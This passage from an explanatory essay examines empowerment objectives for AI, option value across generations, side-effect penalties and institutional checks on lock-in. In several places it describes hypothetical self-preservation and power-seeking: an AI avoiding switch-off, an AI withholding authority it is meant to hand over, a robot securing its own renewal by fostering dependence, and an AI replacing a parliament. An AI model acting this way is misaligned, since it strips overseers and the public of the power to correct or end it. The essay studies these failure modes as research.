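In the second and third versions, an AI that counts bits preserves the valley even though developing it would be better. In the last version, it would still give up the valley for any other gain of more than one bit, although the stakes are hundreds of times higher than in the first.

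The two measures also differ in how long they favour waiting. Quasi-option value disappears once people know what the valley is worth. The extra bit remains as long as the valley is undeveloped, so an AI that controlled the decision would have a reason to postpone it for ever. The robot Heitzig and Potham describe would eventually obey an order to develop the valley, but only if people can give such an order and the robot's model includes their ability to do so.

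Economists have studied both ways of valuing options in general terms. David Kreps (1979) considered people who choose a menu today and an item from it later, without knowing what they will want. If their choices between menus meet certain conditions, these people act as if they valued a menu $A$ by

$$V(A)=\sum_s\,\max_{x\in A}U(x,s)$$

where $s$ runs over the tastes or circumstances they might have later, and $U(x,s)$ is the value of item $x$ in each, with the probability of $s$ already included. In the valley, the menu with both uses is worth $12+6=18$. Preservation alone is worth 12 and development alone is worth 10. The full menu is worth 6 more than the better single item, and this 6 is the quasi-option value. If people could also fill the valley with rubbish, the menu would still be worth 18, because nobody would ever choose that.

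Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990) ranked menus only by the freedom of choice they offer. They required that all menus with a single item offer equal freedom, that two items offer more freedom than one of them alone, and that adding the same new item to two menus never change which offers more. The only ranking that meets all three conditions is by number of items. When people can attain each of their goals with certainty, individual power gives the same ranking, because it is then the logarithm of the number of goals. Being able to fill the valley with rubbish counts as a third option and raises power from 1 bit to 1.58 bits.

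Counting is a special case of Kreps's formula. Suppose there is one possible taste for every item, and a person with that taste values the item at 1 and everything else at 0. The sum is then the number of items on the menu. So an AI that counts options acts as if each were equally likely to be the only thing people will want, with equal stakes in every case. That assumption is defensible for people born in 300 years, whose wants we can hardly guess, but it is a poor one to make about rubbish in a valley.

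Heitzig and Potham's suggestion to weight goals by how likely people are to have them partly corrects this. If people will want the valley preserved with probability 0.4 and developed with probability 0.6, developing it now scores $\log_2 0.6=-0.74$ bits, and keeping both options open scores 0. If the chance that anyone will want it preserved is only 1%, keeping both options open gains only 0.014 bits. The weights still don't reflect how much each goal matters, so a 1% chance of losing a cure for a disease counts the same as a 1% chance of losing a picnic spot.

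An empowerment objective can account for the possibility that people will learn more about how much they will be able to do. Suppose an irreversible reform has a 98% chance of giving every generation 8 bits of empowerment and a 2% chance of giving every generation 0 bits, while without it everyone has 5 bits. There are two generations, with $\xi=\eta=\rho=1$ and no discounting. If nobody will learn anything, the AI does best to adopt the reform at once, for a total disempowerment of 0.048. If the first generation can find out whether the reform works before it affects the second, waiting and then adopting it only if it works lowers the total to 0.036. The AI's reason to wait is then exactly a quasi-option value, measured in disempowerment instead of money. The AI can take this into account only if its model includes the later state in which people know whether the reform works.

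Heitzig and Potham also expect their robot to give people useful information, although they don't prove that it will. Learning what the valley is worth would raise a person's individual power only if at least one goal depends on that value. Suppose the designer adds the goal that the valley is put to its more valuable use. A person who doesn't know what the valley is worth would develop it and attain this goal 60% of the time, while a person who knows can always attain it. With $\zeta=2$, the information raises the person's power from 1.24 bits to 1.58.

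### When a later generation makes the choice

So far, the planner who waits has also been the one who later learns and decides. If the next period is a generation away, other people will decide, and the main uncertainty may be about what they want.

This strengthens the case for waiting in one respect, because later people will know their own preferences without any research. Fisher and Hanemann point out in the 1986 paper that later generations can pollute a lake we cleaned up if they turn out not to care about it, but they can't bring back a lake we let die if they care a great deal. If the probability is 0.4 that the next generation will love the valley and value it at 30, and 0.6 that it will be indifferent, preserving the valley is again worth 26 and developing it 24. An AI that counts options reaches the same decision without estimating anyone's preferences.

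However, uncertainty about later preferences doesn't by itself justify conservation. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, ask how fast a society should use up a fixed stock, such as oil, if people's preferences may change at some unknown date. After the change, people value consuming it either more, by a factor of $1+\alpha$, or less, by a factor of $1-\beta$. If the average of the two factors is 1, the best plan is the same as if preferences would never change. A society should conserve more only if it expects later people to value the resource more on average.

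This result differs from the valley example because what later people learn in the oil model doesn't affect their choices. The change multiplies the value of all later consumption by the same factor, so people use the remaining oil in the same way whether the factor is high or low. The same would be true of the valley if the next generation might care half as much or one and a half times as much about both uses. Preservation would be worth 6 or 18 and development 5 or 15, so everyone would preserve the valley in either case and quasi-option value would be zero. Flexibility is valuable only if later people might make different choices depending on what they turn out to want.

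Beltratti and colleagues also study a resource that people value for its own sake, such as a forest, when it is uncertain how much later people will value it that way. A society then keeps some of the forest permanently, but uncertainty can raise or lower the best amount. If there is only a small chance that later people will care more, the society should keep less forest than if preferences were certain to stay the same. An earlier discussion paper, *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992), is more favourable to conservation and finds that uncertain preferences can have the same effect as a lower discount rate. For example, if a forest's expected value to people rises by 0.5% a year, discounting its benefits at 1% gives the same result as discounting constant benefits at 0.5%.

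Other parts of the argument assume that one person makes both decisions. The value of 26 depends on judging the outcome by the next generation's preferences. Suppose instead that living people are convinced a preserved valley will be worth 20 in the next period, whatever their successors think, and a developed one 10. They expect their successors to preserve it with probability 0.4. By the living generation's own standards, the choices are worth

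| Choice now | Value to the living generation |
|---|---|
| Preserve the valley and bind successors to keep it | $8+20=28$ |
| Develop it now | $14+10=24$ |
| Preserve it and let successors decide | $8+0.4\times20+0.6\times10=22$ |

Leaving the choice open is now the worst option. An extra option can't harm a single decision-maker, who can decline it. But successors with different values may use an option in ways their predecessors would regret, so an AI that follows the living generation's values has a reason to choose lock-in. It would leave the choice open only if its objective gave weight to what later people want, or to their having a choice.

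A single decision-maker who waits bears both the loss and the later gain, but when the choice spans generations, the living give up 6 by not developing the valley and their successors gain 8 on average. Waiting is still better if the AI gives the next generation more than three quarters of the weight it gives the living. A discount factor of 0.99 a year gives the next generation a weight of 0.78 after 25 years, which is just enough, but a factor of 0.98 gives it only 0.60. The comparison also requires a common scale for how much living and unborn people care about the valley. Counting options avoids the need for this scale, but it ignores how much anyone cares.

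What later people want may also depend on what they inherit. If children who grow up among the farms in a developed valley come to value them at 20 instead of 10, developing it now is worth 34, and there is no longer a case for waiting. A single planner who waits learns what the valley is worth, but an AI that plans across generations could influence that value. Empowerment doesn't depend on preferences, which is an advantage here because no change in people's tastes can make up for the bit of empowerment they lose.

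Finally, the two-period calculation gives no weight to people after the second period, and each generation might repeat it with only itself and its children in mind. If each generation that inherits the valley has a 40% chance of preserving it, the chance that it survives three generations is about 6%. An AI that preserves the valley now and then lets each generation decide alone would mostly protect the next generation's choice.

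## Which options to keep open, and who may close them

Some of the choices that people leave to their children would let those children take choices away from the grandchildren. An AI that gives the next generation as much power as possible may therefore harm the generation after it.

### Children and grandchildren

Suppose people alive today have built machines that can enforce a law permanently, and an AI must either hand the machines on or dismantle them. There are 32 possible laws. Without the machines, the children can choose any of the 32 for their own lifetimes, and the grandchildren can do the same, so each generation has 5 bits of individual power. With the machines, the children can also decide which law the grandchildren will live under. This doubles the number of goals they can attain to 64, which is 6 bits. If they use this ability, the grandchildren have one law and 0 bits.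 (These numbers and those below are derived from the formulas of Heitzig and Potham, with one representative person per generation, no discounting, $\zeta=2$ and the other parameters equal to 1.)

| What the AI does | Children | Grandchildren, if the children leave the law open | Grandchildren, if the children fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands the machines on | 6 bits | 5 bits | 0 bits |
| Dismantles them | 5 bits | 5 bits | (cannot happen) |

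An AI hands the machines on if it maximizes the children's power, and dismantles them if it protects the grandchildren's. If the objective includes both generations, the extra bit of power that the children get from the machines lowers total disempowerment by 0.016, while a fixed law raises it by 0.97. The AI then dismantles the machines if the chance that the children will use them to fix the law is above about 1 in 62. If a fixed law would bind 100 generations instead of one, the AI dismantles them at a chance of about 1 in 6,200.

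The AI may badly overestimate that chance. When it calculates what one person can do, it predicts everyone else's behaviour by averaging over all the goals they might have. Half of the children's 64 goals concern the grandchildren's law, so if the AI weights all goals equally, it predicts that the children will fix the law half the time, though real parents might hardly ever want to. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to be especially reluctant to give people the means to harm others, because it is averse to inequality. But they acknowledge that they did not study people's ability to influence others' power, which is what this conflict is about.

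A designer could exclude goals about later people's laws from the list of possible goals. The machines would then add nothing to the children's power, and the conflict would disappear. But the designer would have to separate these goals from others that also concern later people, such as leaving them a forest. Heitzig and Potham suggest elsewhere that every state in the AI's model be treated as a possible goal, which would restore the excluded goals.

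### Irreversible acts that widen later choice

Dismantling the machines is irreversible, but it protects the grandchildren's choices. Eradicating a disease is similar. Suppose a disease leaves one person in ten with 0 bits of empowerment, and everyone else has 10 bits. Eradicating it removes one of the 1,024 goals open to a healthy person, namely spreading the disease, and so reduces that person's empowerment by 0.0014 bits. But everyone who would have caught the disease gains about 10 bits, and total disempowerment falls by 99%.

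Entrenching a right can work the same way. If each generation has a 10% chance of abolishing elections for good, elections have only a 35% chance of surviving ten generations. A clause that nobody can repeal takes one option away from each generation, but as long as it holds, everyone keeps the options that elections give them.

Whether to close an option depends on how it would affect everyone else's options. This is easier to judge for a disease than for a right, because a clause that protects elections may also fix who can vote in them. The original US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. This protected some people's choices by denying others nearly all of theirs. A permanent right also needs a permanent enforcer. An AI's job is finished once it has dismantled the machines, but an AI that guards elections for ever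 needs much the same powers as one that enforces any other constitution.

### Protecting options without listing people

Researchers have also tried to protect options without specifying whose they are. This work began with attempts to prevent side effects. An AI instructed only to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way, because nobody told it that the vase mattered. A simple remedy is to penalize the AI whenever it can no longer return to the starting state, but then the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

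Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty that grows with the number of possibilities lost:

$$d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}\max\big(R(b,s)-R(x,s),\,0\big)$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $b$ is a baseline (the state the world would be in by default), and $R(x,s)$ measures how easily the AI can get from $x$ to $s$, on a scale of 0 (never) to 1 (certain). The sum covers all $n$ states. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this penalty detects swaps that leave empowerment unchanged. In the earlier example, 64 television channels replaced 64 goals that required a forest, and the total stayed at 10 bits. If each goal is a separate state, relative reachability gives a penalty of 64/1,088, or about 0.06, because the new channels don't cancel the loss.

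Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalized the idea to attainable utility preservation, in which the AI keeps its ability to earn a range of auxiliary rewards. The designer subtracts from its ordinary reward

$$\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the AI could expect to earn on auxiliary reward $i$ if it takes action $a$ now, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Gains count against the AI as well as losses. An AI that avoids being switched off becomes better able to earn rewards, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects.

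Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, instead reward the AI for being able to carry out a randomly chosen later task. The reward is discounted by the number of steps the task would take the AI or an imaginary agent starting from the baseline, whichever is slower. With a discount factor of 0.9, a task the AI could finish in two steps and the imaginary agent in five is worth $0.9^5\approx0.59$. A task that would have become impossible anyway is worth nothing, so the AI has no reason to keep it possible.

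In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a person about to eat it. The AI took the dish away unless it used a baseline. In another, the future-task reward stopped the AI from pushing a box irretrievably into a corner, but penalizing the loss of the starting state did not. The exact method ran out of memory in a puzzle with three boxes. A learned approximation caused about one side effect per run there, compared with three for an AI with no safeguard.

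These methods are attractive for protecting future people because nobody has to predict who will exist or how many people there will be. But if the description of each state of the world records which particular people are alive, identity still matters, because almost anything the AI does changes who is born and so makes many states unreachable. The designer would need a coarser description that treats states as the same when they contain different people with the same opportunities.

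### The choice of baseline

All three methods compare the world with a default, and every default that researchers have tried gives the AI a reason to do something unwanted. The last column of the table shows what each of these faults would mean for later generations.

| Baseline | Fault in the small worlds | Counterpart across generations |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The AI takes food from someone who is about to eat it | The AI stops later people from making irreversible choices of their own |
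| The world if the AI had never acted | The AI rescues a vase, collects its reward and puts the vase back to be broken | The AI cures a disease and then lets it return |
| The world if the AI skips only its next action | The AI opens a door and leaves it open, and the wind knocks over a vase | The AI starts a slow loss of skills and has no reason to halt it |

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that nobody has found a baseline that prevents harmful undoing and still lets an AI clean up after itself. They add that doing nothing isn't always safe, for instance when an AI is driving on a motorway. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's 2021 proposal to judge an AI's performance against a different reference point, an AI that always delegates to a human. If this were the baseline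 for later generations, it would include whatever living people would do to bind their successors.

Lindner and colleagues also object that these methods discourage good side effects. If an AI that runs a chemical plant found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage the AI from using it. Relative reachability would likewise penalize eradicating a disease, because every state that contains the disease becomes unreachable and the method gives no credit for what healthy people can now do. The methods are therefore poor at identifying protective commitments.

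### What the AI can reach and what people can

Heitzig and Potham note a more basic fault in these methods, which measure what the AI can achieve rather than what people can. Suppose an AI replaces a parliament that could pass any of 32 laws. Before, the AI had an even chance of persuading parliament to pass whichever law it wanted. Afterwards, it can impose any of them. The people's power has fallen from 5 bits to 0, but no law has become harder for the AI to reach, so the relative reachability penalty is 0.

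Attainable utility preservation does penalize the change, because it counts gains. If each law is an auxiliary reward worth 1, the AI's prospects rise from 0.5 to 1 for all 32 laws, and the fraction in the formula equals 1. With Turner and colleagues' default of $\lambda=0.67$, the AI still takes over if doing so adds more than 0.67 to its ordinary reward. In their experiments, completing a task was worth 1.

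In *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), the AI earns extra reward according to how well others, rather than the AI itself, can expect to do after it has finished. The designer lists possible interests and their probabilities, without having to say how many people hold them. The reward can depend on the average, the worst case or the person who is worst off. This is much closer to what an objective for future people needs. However, the method assumes that everyone who acts after the AI follows fixed habits, so it doesn't address what one future generation might do to the next. *Be Considerate* also warns that if others' prospects are bad, the AI may avoid the penalty by never finishing. An AI with political authority might similarly avoid handing it over.

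*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) replaces the penalty with a veto. The networks are trained in a small world where people ask for water that may be poisoned. The system scores each action by the worst harm that could still follow if the AI acts as well as possible afterwards, and it blocks actions that score badly whenever a better one exists. For example, when the water is poisoned and two steps remain, turning to another task does no immediate harm but leaves too little time to fetch clean water, so the system blocks it. In the main experiment, the trained networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, while a version that judged only immediate harm did cause some. No reward can outweigh the veto, whereas a large enough reward could outweigh the penalty in the parliament example. But the guarantee covers only worlds whose rules the designer has fully specified,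 and this one had just 27 kinds of situation.

Developers of AI agents built on language models have worked on a narrower version of the problem. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that most of this work tests whether models recognize risky actions, while some systems restrict what an agent can do as it runs. *POLAR* (2026), for example, grades each action by whether the agent can undo it or make up for it. Cancelling a booking at a loss of 20% would score 0.8, and using something up irreversibly scores 0. This method suits bookings and deleted files, but laws are harder to grade because a law that parliament can repeal on paper may be impossible to repeal in practice.

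### Whether later people would use their options well

Keeping options open helps only if somebody uses them well. The philosopher Lukas Gloor raised this objection to a common argument for preventing human extinction, which holds that our descendants will know more than we do and can still end or limit civilization if that turns out to be best. Gloor replies that if wise and altruistic people control the future, they will already have averted most bad outcomes, and that the worst outcomes are likely where such people have lost control, so nobody will use the option there. The online essay *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects this and similar objections.

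A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose careful people are in charge in 80 of 100 possible futures and careless people in the other 20. An uncorrected mistake does 1 unit of damage in each careful future and 10 in each careless one. Careful people correct it 90% of the time and careless people 10%. The option to correct it then prevents $72+20=92$ of the 280 units of damage that would otherwise occur. If careless people also corrected it 90% of the time, the option would prevent 252.

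Gloor accepts that option value still makes preventing extinction considerably more important. Some risks will remain even after long reflection, and our descendants may discover considerations that change which risks matter most. A reader of the essay points out that the objection concerns extinction and doesn't show that keeping options open is generally futile. Another says that preventing undesirable lock-in seems good whatever one expects of the future. The essay's author mostly agrees, but notes that a bad lock-in could prevent something worse.

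For an empowerment objective, the objection is mainly a reason to care about who holds an option. A dictator's ability to restore elections is of little use to anyone else. If ten independent groups could restore them, and each had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 65%. But if each group could also abolish elections for good, with the same 10% chance, one of them probably would. Closing an option should therefore require many people to agree, while a few people should be able to reopen it.

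### Radical optionality

In 2026 Charlie Bullock and Christoph Winter of the Institute for Law & AI applied similar reasoning to governments in a proposal called "radical optionality", which Bullock (2026) describes in AI Frontiers. They argue that because nobody knows when AI will transform society or how dangerous it will be, governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later. Governments should protect whistleblowers, require companies to report on their systems, share information securely and hire skilled staff. They should also encourage security at AI laboratories, support independent testing and avoid overriding state laws too early or too broadly.

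Bullock claims that such measures improve security without significantly harming innovation, but the article doesn't estimate the harm. Reporting rules and whistleblower protection probably do little harm compared with a ban on training new systems. Competing for staff could be expensive, since Bullock says governments probably can't match private salaries. The article cites Britain's AI Security Institute, which has ten times the funding of its American counterpart, as evidence that public investment works.

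Bullock expects people who are confident that strict regulation would do more good than harm to find the proposal too weak. Bullock also expects libertarians to suspect that a government with new powers will find reasons to use them, and concedes that abuse is possible. One reader of the article objects that the US Supreme Court had just let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which makes it hard to build an independent expert staff. Another says the harder problem is deciding when to use the new powers. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) addresses part of that problem by recommending that public institutions monitor what AI can do, so that they notice when new kinds of harm become plausible. It also recommends that their rules work whether AI progress slows, continues or speeds up.

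The proposal is most useful if dangers appear gradually enough for a government to notice and respond. If a company or a state could make its position permanent within months, a government that had only collected reports might act too late. Radical optionality preserves the government's options, which may differ from the people's. Better information and more staff would help a government impose lock-in as well as prevent it.

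### Who may close an option

Existing institutions offer three ways to limit who may make an arrangement permanent.

| Method | Who decides | If nobody acts | What it handles badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment rule | A large majority, sometimes more than once | The arrangement stays | A large majority that wants to bind its successors |
| Sunset clause | Whoever is in charge when the arrangement expires | The arrangement ends | Losses that expiry can't reverse |
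| Trustee for future people | An office that represents them | Depends on the trustee's powers | A government that can dismiss the trustee |

Amendment rules make change difficult without ruling it out. In the United States, two thirds of both houses of Congress can propose an amendment, and three quarters of the states must then approve it. But such rules protect harmful arrangements as firmly as useful ones, so closing an option should require more agreement than reopening it. Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. Requiring two successive generations to agree before an option is closed would be a strong safeguard. If each generation has a 10% chance of wanting to abolish elections for good, this rule raises the chance that elections survive ten generations from 35% to 92%.

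An AI could follow this rule by asking different people to confirm. Heitzig and Potham's robot asks the same person again, which catches mistakes but not a deliberate wish to restrict one's successors. Waiting a generation to eradicate a disease would be bad, though, because people would keep dying in the meantime. The AI could act sooner when the only option that would be lost is one of harming others, but somebody other than the AI should decide which cases qualify.

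Sunset clauses make an arrangement lapse unless people renew it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends them for AI systems' authority to make decisions. They suit authority better than physical changes such as felling a forest, which can't be undone when permission expires. Applying them to everything would also remove useful protections, so a guarantee of elections, for example, should not expire with the AI's authority.

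The main danger is that renewal becomes automatic. Heitzig and Potham's robot would probably resist destruction, because people would lose its help for good. If its authority were about to expire, it would have a similar reason to secure a renewal, perhaps by making people more dependent on it. An AI could instead treat the expiry date as fixed when it plans, and prepare people to manage without it. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes public AI infrastructure, which would help because people would not have to choose between renewing one company's system and having none.

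Trustees can represent people who can't yet speak for themselves. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can review public bodies and recommend changes but can't overrule them. *The Digital Gorilla* suggests that organizations that deploy AI should have fiduciary obligations, like those a trustee owes a beneficiary, and recommends independent oversight bodies that can demand evidence. A trustee would mostly be guessing about what people in 2200 will want. It is easier to defend their ability to amend their laws, because that doesn't require knowing which laws they will want.

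The AI could report to the trustee which options an action would close and for whom, and wait for approval before closing them permanently. The trustee would have a veto, as in Balogh's system, so that no gain for living people, however large, could override it. The AI shouldn't be the trustee, because it would then approve its own forecasts.

An AI with an empowerment objective would probably not adopt these limits by itself. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to make binding commitments when it can, because people plan better if they know how it will behave. But in the case they analyse, the robot commits itself to the behaviour that scores highest on its objective, so it would accept an expiry date or a trustee's veto only if that raised its score. If the objective leaves out the grandchildren, a rule that protects them but disadvantages the children lowers the score, so the designer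 or the law would have to impose it.
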